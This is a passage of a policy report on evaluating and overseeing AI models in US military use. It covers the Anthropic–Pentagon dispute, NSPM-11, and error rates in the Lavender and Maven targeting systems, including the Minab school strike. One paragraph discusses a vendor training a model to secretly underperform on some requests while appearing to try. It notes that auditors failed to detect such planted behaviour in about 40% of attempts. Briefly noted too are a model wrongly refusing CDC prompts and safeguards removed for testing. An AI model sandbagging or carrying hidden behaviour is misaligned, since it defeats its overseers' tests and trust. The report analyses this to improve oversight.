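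By then CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* explains that CAISI also studies versions with weakened safeguards or none. A public model might refuse a question about growing a pathogen, so testers would learn little about whether it could answer. Somebody who stole the model or bypassed its safeguards could still get the answer.

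The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, presumably because some of the test material is secret. Test questions that show the hardest steps in making a weapon, for example, would be useful to anyone trying to make one. Commerce Department scientists are unlikely to know all those steps, so in November 2024 the institute set up an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with specialists from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and other agencies.

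Anthropic made a similar arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear warheads. Together they built a classifier, a program that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was right about 96% of the time in early tests. Neither could easily have built it alone, because it required both the agency's knowledge of the warning signs and the company's software expertise.

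These tests and tools deal mainly with what a model might help a malicious person to do, and leave out most of what a military user needs to know. If an intelligence unit wants a model to summarise 500 intercepted messages a day, its commander needs to know how often a summary omits or invents a threat, and whether the analysts notice. Tests of whether the model could help someone build a bomb do not measure either. CAISI does sometimes measure ordinary performance, and found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model lagged in accuracy, security and cost. But even a good general score might not apply to the unit's messages, which may be in dialect or full of code words. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, so it cannot keep an unsuitable model out of use the way an aviation regulator can with an aircraft.

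### From the laboratory to the Pentagon

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in the Anthropic dispute, describes how Claude reached military users. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

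| Stage | Who checks | What they check | What Anthropic sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Anthropic, and CAISI by agreement | Mainly dangerous capabilities | The whole model and its own tests |
| Approval of the supplier | A Pentagon security agency | Whether the company can support classified work | Its own part of the vetting |
| Before operational use | Cloud providers and the Pentagon | Security, and answers to realistic prompts | Feedback and requests from the Pentagon |
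| In service | The Pentagon and its contractors | How the model performs in real work | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores assigned to them |

The Pentagon's tests before operational use come closest to checking whether a model is fit for a military task. Testers write prompts that mimic real applications, then compare the model's answers with human answers and with baselines for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, which makes them more independent than an audit the seller pays for. However, the Pentagon is also the customer, and it can keep the results secret.

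In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy for military customers was purely contractual, and the company would have had no technical means of finding out if an officer had broken it.

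### Two limits and an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its AI platforms, and told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military policy was already looser than its public one, permitting offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

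Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. A good test of Claude's performance could in principle support or refute that claim. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Testers could check whether Claude collects too much, but legislators would have to decide whether the law is adequate.

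The Pentagon objected mainly to a private company having authority over military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. Michael later said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, the complaint was serious, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to grant an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

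Makers of military equipment often set limits for technical reasons. An engine manufacturer may specify a maximum temperature, but a pilot in trouble can decide to exceed it, whereas exceeding Anthropic's limits would have broken a contract. The company could instead have given the Pentagon test results and a written finding that Claude made too many errors for autonomous attacks. This would have given commanders the same information without giving Anthropic a veto, but they could have ignored the finding, which Anthropic wanted to prevent.

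Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with anyone who worked with the Pentagon. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

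Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped build the nuclear classifier, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

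### Two courts

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply-chain laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and noted that no American company had received the designation before.

The government made its technical case in a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that could contain backdoors. In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found no support for this in the record. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. A delivered model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The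 government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She was unconvinced that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract and written "I think we are very close here." Officials also kept discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had made a similar point at a hearing in the Washington case in May, arguing that the government could simply not buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

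The government's argument about what might happen before delivery was stronger. Lawfare, a legal publication, summarises the government's concern that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce the company's own moral views. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument and upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks. The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the court's reluctance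 to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during "an active military conflict". That conflict was the campaign against Iran, in which American forces reportedly used Claude.

A company could train a model to do poor work on certain requests while appearing to try, and the Pentagon's tests might miss this kind of hidden guardrail. In the AuditBench experiments, AI auditors with the best set of tools still failed to identify a planted behaviour in about 40% of attempts. But any supplier could plant a hidden guardrail, including those that replaced Anthropic. Anthropic differed from them in having openly objected to two uses, and a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to keep quiet. The designation therefore did little to solve the technical problem, and better tests for hidden behaviour, applied to every vendor, would have done more.

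Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

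### Memorandum 11

While the courts were considering the designation, the White House made its position on vendors general policy. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, from several suppliers, and to ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

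| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Which conditions, and how to treat rare failures |
| Robust | Keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | What level, and how far from the intended conditions |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Whether the vendor does this in training or the user does it later |
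| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results, and correct it as needed | Who monitors it, and how fast they must act |

The definitions are sensible, but a contract would have to fill in the last column. Testing also cannot prove that a system will perform "without failure."

The memorandum left these details to later documents. By 3 September, 90 days after signing, the Pentagon was to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and other officials were to issue a policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. A plan for computing facilities, including a test range for national security AI, was due the same day. The agencies had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and a joint strategy for assurance. Both dates have passed, but outsiders can't tell whether a document they haven't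 seen is late or secret. The testing methods go to two White House officials for review, and the agencies have to publish them only "where appropriate".

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe this as a ban on "kill switches". A military customer has good reason to want such a ban, because a supplier that could switch off a model remotely might do so in a payment dispute, and an enemy who broke into the supplier's computers could do so during a battle.

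It is less clear whether the ban covers limits like Anthropic's. A clause in a usage policy does not physically prevent anything, and Anthropic had no kill switch. But a clause could "prevent use" if the customer obeys it, and so could training that makes a model refuse certain requests. The memorandum separately tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. That provision does not mention usage limits, but Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, interprets it as aimed at companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. A cautious vendor would probably read it the same way, and might hesitate to tell a customer that its model was unfit for a task.

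### Correcting a model after delivery

A ban on unapproved changes lets an auditor be more confident that the model in service is the one that passed the tests. The supplier of an ordinary online service can replace a model without telling anyone.

The disadvantage is that faults take longer to find and correct. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of this and worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. On a classified network, an analyst would have to notice a similar fault and find someone allowed to describe it to the vendor. Engineers who could not see the original prompts would have to reproduce the fault with invented ones. They might then have to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and the cloud provider would have to test. Users would have to work around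 the fault in the meantime.

Faults that nobody notices are worse. Analysts will not complain about a model that omits one report in 200, because they never see what is missing. A company can study patterns across huge numbers of conversations on its commercial service, but only the customer can do this on a classified network. The Pentagon would need its own staff to sample the model's work, check it against the source material and count the errors.

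The memorandum restricts disabling and changing a system but does not forbid vendors to observe it, so they could help correct faults using what they know about how their own models fail. A contract could let a few of a vendor's cleared employees study logs inside the customer's network and recommend corrections. The government would still decide whether to install them. It could also require vendors to report any fault they find in a related commercial model, since models that share training methods may share weaknesses. Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading company's talent and technology.

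Using several vendors makes a country less dependent on any one of them, but it requires more testing. If five models are available for 20 military tasks, there are 100 combinations to test, and a new version of one model requires 20 more tests. An office told to bring in the newest models "without delay" will be tempted to rely on the laboratories' general evaluations instead of testing each model on each task.

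### Laboratory tests and defence safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that those evaluations are inadequate. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In their account, safety engineering starts with a decision about how much harm is tolerable. During the Cold War, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then analyse how a plant might fail and whether it would stay below that limit. Starr thought technical experts should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

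AI laboratories usually start from the model and ask what it can do. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle. A model's score on puzzles is likewise little evidence of how well it would identify targets. They also object to laboratories using the term "safety case" for arguments that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a failure rate or defining catastrophe. An official who knows the military meaning of the term may think the laboratory has shown much more than it has.

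They make the same complaint about the Pentagon. Its Task Force Lima was set up to develop a way of evaluating such models for defence, but it also concentrated on general capabilities. It ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experiments. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

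Khlaaf and Myers West give the four safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems as an example of a proper threshold. Each level sets a range for how often a system may fail when called upon. If trials are independent and resemble real use, the 3/*n* rule gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a system fails no more often than its level allows.

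| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures when called upon | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

These numbers are far more manageable than the billions of flight hours an airliner would need, because a language model can answer 30,000 prompts quickly. Marking the answers takes longer. A specialist who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. An enemy could also create conditions that the prompts did not cover. Still, for a narrow task such as spotting threats in intercepted messages, a laboratory or a ministry could use existing methods to meet the demand for a measured failure rate.

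Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they reject human performance as a standard. A commander who doesn't use a model to sort messages will use tired analysts, who miss threats too, so the comparison matters. They are right that AI fails differently from people, though, and a fault in a model can affect every unit that uses it on the same day. They also treat many of the capabilities that laboratories test for as speculative, which now looks wrong for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos through a programme for defending software, and news reports soon described the National Security Agency deploying it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are useful, but they don't measure whether a model is fit for a military task.

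Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, defends Memorandum 11's approach. Under the Biden administration, frontier models went to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Nguyen says the national security agencies will now do their own testing and make assurance a term of the contract, with termination as the penalty. They also plan to develop the staff, methods and test range to check whether a vendor has complied. A department that knows its own missions can test for them, which CAISI's general evaluations do not do.

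Such a contract could satisfy much of the critics' case if it set numerical requirements. For the intelligence unit, it might require the model to miss fewer than 1% of threats, tested on a secret set of 2,000 past messages that each contained one threat. The model could miss up to 12 and still demonstrate a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Analysts from outside the office buying the model would mark the results. The vendor would be paid only after the model passed, and each new version would have to pass again with fresh messages. Somebody would still have to choose the 1% threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic deliberation about such thresholds, and Nguyen wants Congress to put the memorandum's assurance rules into law, so the two sides are closer on this than they might appear.

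The customer may not enforce the contract. Britain's Nimrod team had a contract and an independent adviser, but still signed off a safety case it had not read carefully. The Pentagon is under orders to adopt AI quickly, and the memorandum sets no specific penalty for an agency that deploys a model without testing it properly. The memorandum does make commanders and agency heads accountable. Horowitz welcomes this as consistent with Biden's policy, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

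Congress could ask the vendors what the tests found, but on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. The department that deployed a model may therefore have a say in what vendors tell Congress about how often it failed.

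## Targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

Error rates matter most in software that helps armed forces choose whom or what to bomb, but outsiders know very little about how often such software is wrong. Anonymous officers gave journalists an error rate for Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, but nobody outside the army can check it. American forces used the Maven Smart System with Claude against Iran in 2026, and one of their missiles hit a school on the first day. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into that strike, so the software's role in it is still unclear.

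### What officers said about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender as a program designed to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as a potential bombing target. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed sources, repeated their account that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and that its training data included civil defence workers.

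The officers said the army gave sweeping approval for using Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred entries and, Ynetnews reports, put the system's accuracy at 90%. After the approval, officers did not have to find out why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the person was male.

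At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking a target's sex would catch women the program had marked by mistake but miss every wrongly marked man. Common Dreams quotes an officer who blamed most of the errors on phones that militants had passed to other people. A brother or male neighbour who now carried the phone would pass the check.

### What 90% accuracy leaves out

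The army has not published the sample, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the staff checked 300 entries and found 30 wrong. The estimated error rate would be 10%, or 3,700 people in a list of 37,000. Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,150 people. Checking 1,200 entries and finding the same error rate would narrow the range to about 3,100 to 4,400.

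Even with a larger sample, the error rate would depend on what the staff meant by "correct". +972 Magazine reports that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted civil defence workers as correctly marked. If 15 of the 270 "correct" entries were such workers, the error rate would rise to 15%, or 5,550 people. Staff who relied on the same phone records as the program could also have missed phones that had passed to new users.

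The officers called the sample random, but they may have meant random within some part of the list. Staff could most easily confirm people the army already had plenty of intelligence on, and the program was probably most accurate for those people too.

The army also had to choose the score at which a person went on the list. The phrase "as many as 37,000" suggests that the number varied, and Ynetnews quotes an officer who described constant pressure to supply more targets. Suppose the staff drew their sample from a list of 15,000 people, 10% of whom were there by mistake. If the army then lowered the threshold and added 22,000 more people, 30% of them by mistake, the full list would contain 8,100 mistakes, an error rate of 22%, but officers could still quote the 90% figure from the original check.

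Even an accurate error rate would not include the civilians who died near a correctly identified militant. That omission is serious because, according to the officers, the army also marked people's homes for possible air strikes.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian, which also published the officers' claims. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says its rules require an analyst to assess each potential target independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and a commander then to judge each strike individually. The rules also forbid treating a person's presence in the database as sufficient grounds for an attack. The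 IDF adds that such tools reduce the risk of error, but it gives no error rate with or without them.

Much of the IDF's statement is about what the rules require, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have recorded an independent check. They conflict more directly over the software. The IDF says it does not predict whether someone is a militant, but a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction.

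+972 Magazine supports its case with a 2021 book that argues for a machine that could generate thousands of potential targets. The magazine identified the book's author, "Brigadier General Y.S.", as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book is evidence that a senior officer wanted such a machine, but Lavender may have been more modest. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

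Outsiders have had little success in learning more. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no reply by publication. An auditor with access to the software could quickly determine whether it produced scores, and the system's records might show how long officers spent on each name.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

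The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. According to Democracy Now!, Google withdrew after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now does much more than recognise objects in images. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a March talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield in Iran. He said it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested which weapons to use.

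Accounts of Claude's role in the bombing of Iran differ. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may be one of wording, because a point of interest becomes a target when somebody approves it.

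The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. That figure isn't comparable to the 1,000 suggestions, because it counts strikes over several days rather than suggestions on a single day. An auditor would want to know how many suggestions people rejected, and why. Rejecting 200 of the 1,000 would probably mean that reviewers were doing some checking, while rejecting only two would mean either that the suggestions were excellent or that automation bias had led reviewers to approve nearly everything.

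The best public accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Palantir may have improved the system since. The figures also cover only object recognition in images, so they have little bearing on the most serious known mistake of the Iran campaign, in which the building was easy to see but the information about it was out of date.

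### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials say it killed more than 150 people, around 120 of them schoolchildren. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a December 2025 satellite image showing a wall between the two and people in front of the school.

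The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the mistake happened. American intelligence had once classified the school building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. Commanders can request "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for the school.

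In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and outdated information for the strike. The New York Times reported that month that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentioned a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

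All of these reports could be accurate even if AI did not cause the strike. If Maven took the building's status from the official database, it might have recommended the school as a target because the database still listed the building as a naval facility. A simple program that sorted the same database could have made the same mistake. AI would be more to blame if Maven had received newer images but did not use them, or if reviewers trusted its recommendation more than they would have trusted an old database entry.

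### The official inquiry

An initial US investigation indicated that US forces were probably responsible, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The Pentagon began a further investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon has disclosed nothing about the software. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role because the investigation was pending, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

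Congress has tried to obtain the findings. In June, senators sought to block Defence Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released its report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Common Dreams reported in October that the department intended to wait until after the November midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). It does not appear to have released the report since. Security concerns don't explain that timing well, because anything in the report that would help Iran before an election would help it just as much afterwards.

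Outsiders have meanwhile established much about the strike's effects. The conflict research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from videos, human rights reports and interviews.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site without adequately verifying it. The Los Angeles Times account focuses on an outdated record of what the building was. Both accounts could be right, but the two problems would need different fixes. A better database would correct the building's status but would not show whether a commander was inside.

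*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that the mission attributed another strike that day to the United States. The strike killed 22 civilians in the city of Lamerd. It also reports that Central Command denies responsibility.

### What an investigator would need

After an airliner crash, investigators can usually recover a flight recorder that was already running before the accident. The equivalent for a targeting system is a log of every query, output and approval. When Claude is used on a classified network, only the Pentagon could keep that log. Secrecy is a weak argument against keeping it but a better one against publishing it in full, because the full log would show how quickly American forces strike a target after spotting it. An enemy could use that information to decide how often to move its missile launchers.

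Investigators would also need the version of Claude in use on 28 February, with Maven's settings and the instructions it gave the model. They could then repeat the original queries, several times each because a language model may answer the same question differently, and replace the old record of the school with a correct one. If the recommendation disappeared, the record was probably the main problem. This test may already be difficult because the Pentagon told its offices in March to remove Anthropic's products, and they may not have preserved the full setup. The department could reasonably keep the version from the public, because an enemy might look for weaknesses in a similar commercial model, but that reason doesn't justify withholding it from investigators with clearance.

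The military's case for secrecy is strongest for data sources. Publishing an intercepted call might lead an enemy to change phones, and identifying an informant could get that person killed. Much of the important information about Minab is less sensitive. The Pentagon could give the date of the satellite image and say that the analyst's note never reached the target database. Neither disclosure would reveal how a satellite works or who supplied information. Admitting that a database was unlinked might still help an enemy guess which of its buildings American records describe wrongly, but the Pentagon can remove that danger by correcting the records.

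Investigators examining operator actions would want to know what reviewers saw on their screens, how long they looked and whether anyone asked for vetting. The military has good reason to protect the names of junior staff, who might face reprisals, but it could publish the sequence of decisions without naming them. It may also worry that people will be less candid if their answers could support a war-crimes prosecution. Civil aviation has a similar problem and usually separates safety investigations from criminal ones.

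Israel could release two even less sensitive figures, the median time analysts spent on each Lavender entry and the share of entries they rejected. Hamas could not learn from either figure whom the program had marked or how, and together the figures would do much to show whether the officers or the IDF described the reviews accurately.

Investigating one strike can reveal what caused a mistake, but not how common that mistake is. To estimate that, investigators would have to examine a random sample drawn from all strikes, including those nobody had complained about. Even if they examined 300 of 3,000 targets and found no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit would be nearly 30 mistaken targets among the 3,000.

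## Government audits of the Pentagon's AI

Three American oversight bodies are entitled to see much of what the Pentagon withholds from journalists and foreign investigators. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran when it was called the General Accounting Office, works for Congress. The other two are the Pentagon's inspector general and its operational test office, which tests weapons in realistic conditions. In October 2026 GAO reported on how well the Pentagon follows its own principles for safe AI. The ten projects it asked about varied widely in how they followed the principles, and the division that promotes them had filled only three of its ten posts. GAO relied on what officials said about their systems and did not test the systems.

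### What each watchdog may see, publish and stop

| | Answers to | May see | Publishes | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Congress | Nearly all Pentagon records, including secret ones, but the president can close some intelligence files | Public reports, and classified versions for Congress | Nothing |
| Inspector general | The defence secretary and Congress | Department records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | Public reports, sometimes redacted | Nothing |
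| Operational test office | The defence secretary, with reports to Congress | Any test data or records its director considers necessary | An annual public report, and classified reports on some weapons | Inadequate test plans, and full production of a major weapon before testing ends |

If the Pentagon refuses to hand over a record, the head of GAO can sue, but the threat is weak. GAO has sued for records only once, in 2002, over Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and the judge dismissed the case. GAO relies more on Congress, which can cut a programme's budget if the Pentagon ignores a recommendation.

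The inspector general could subpoena test results that a supplier treats as a trade secret. However, the defence secretary can forbid an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence if the secretary decides that national security requires this and explains the decision to Congress. An audit of a targeting system would involve both. The president can also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

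Only the operational test office can delay a program. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has approved the test plan, the testers have finished and the director has reported the results to Congress. The secretary can still buy the weapon after a bad report, whereas SUBSAFE's officials can keep a submarine in port. The Pentagon can also buy many copies of a weapon before full production begins. Late tests delayed approval for full production of the F-35 fighter until March 2024, by which time Lockheed Martin had built more than 900 of them.

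The production rule suits aircraft better than software. A fleet takes years to build, so testers can still catch a fault before most of the aircraft are built. The Pentagon can give thousands of users access to a language model in a day, so the office has no later production decision to delay.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, assessed the Pentagon against its own promises. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six "tenets" for applying them in 2021. In 2022 it listed 64 pieces of work to put the tenets into practice. It calls this approach Responsible AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the armed services, commands and defence agencies carry it out.

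GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organisations between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, imagery and weapons of mass destruction. Some of the projects were close to combat, such as the counter-camouflage and target recognition projects mentioned in Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

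Four respondents told GAO that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

An office that has identified no risks may be at an early stage or may never have looked for any. The difference matters for a target-recognition system because engineers need a list of hazards to begin a safety case. Not knowing about monitoring is also a serious gap if the system contains a commercial model, because only the customer can observe the model's performance on a classified network.

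The answers on governance were better. All ten organisations had taken at least one step, nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. At least two therefore had an oversight body, or plans for one, but had not started to define what it would do.

GAO warns readers not to generalise from these ten projects to the department. CDAO officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. Even if the ten were a random sample, finding that four had no matching requirements would give a 95% range of about 17% to 69% for the whole department. Outsiders cannot easily draw a better sample, because the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies have to submit, as GAO noted in an earlier audit. The survey was also 14 months old when GAO published it, although the auditors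 had updated their project summaries to March 2026.

Two of the answers concern whether civilian methods can work in classified settings. The Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force respondent complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. The Pentagon could solve the Marine Corps' problem by checking the tools for security and copying them onto the classified network. The Air Force would need contracts that require suppliers to disclose this information, because government auditors cannot get it from the Air Force if the suppliers never provided it.

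### Three staff and 29 unfinished tasks

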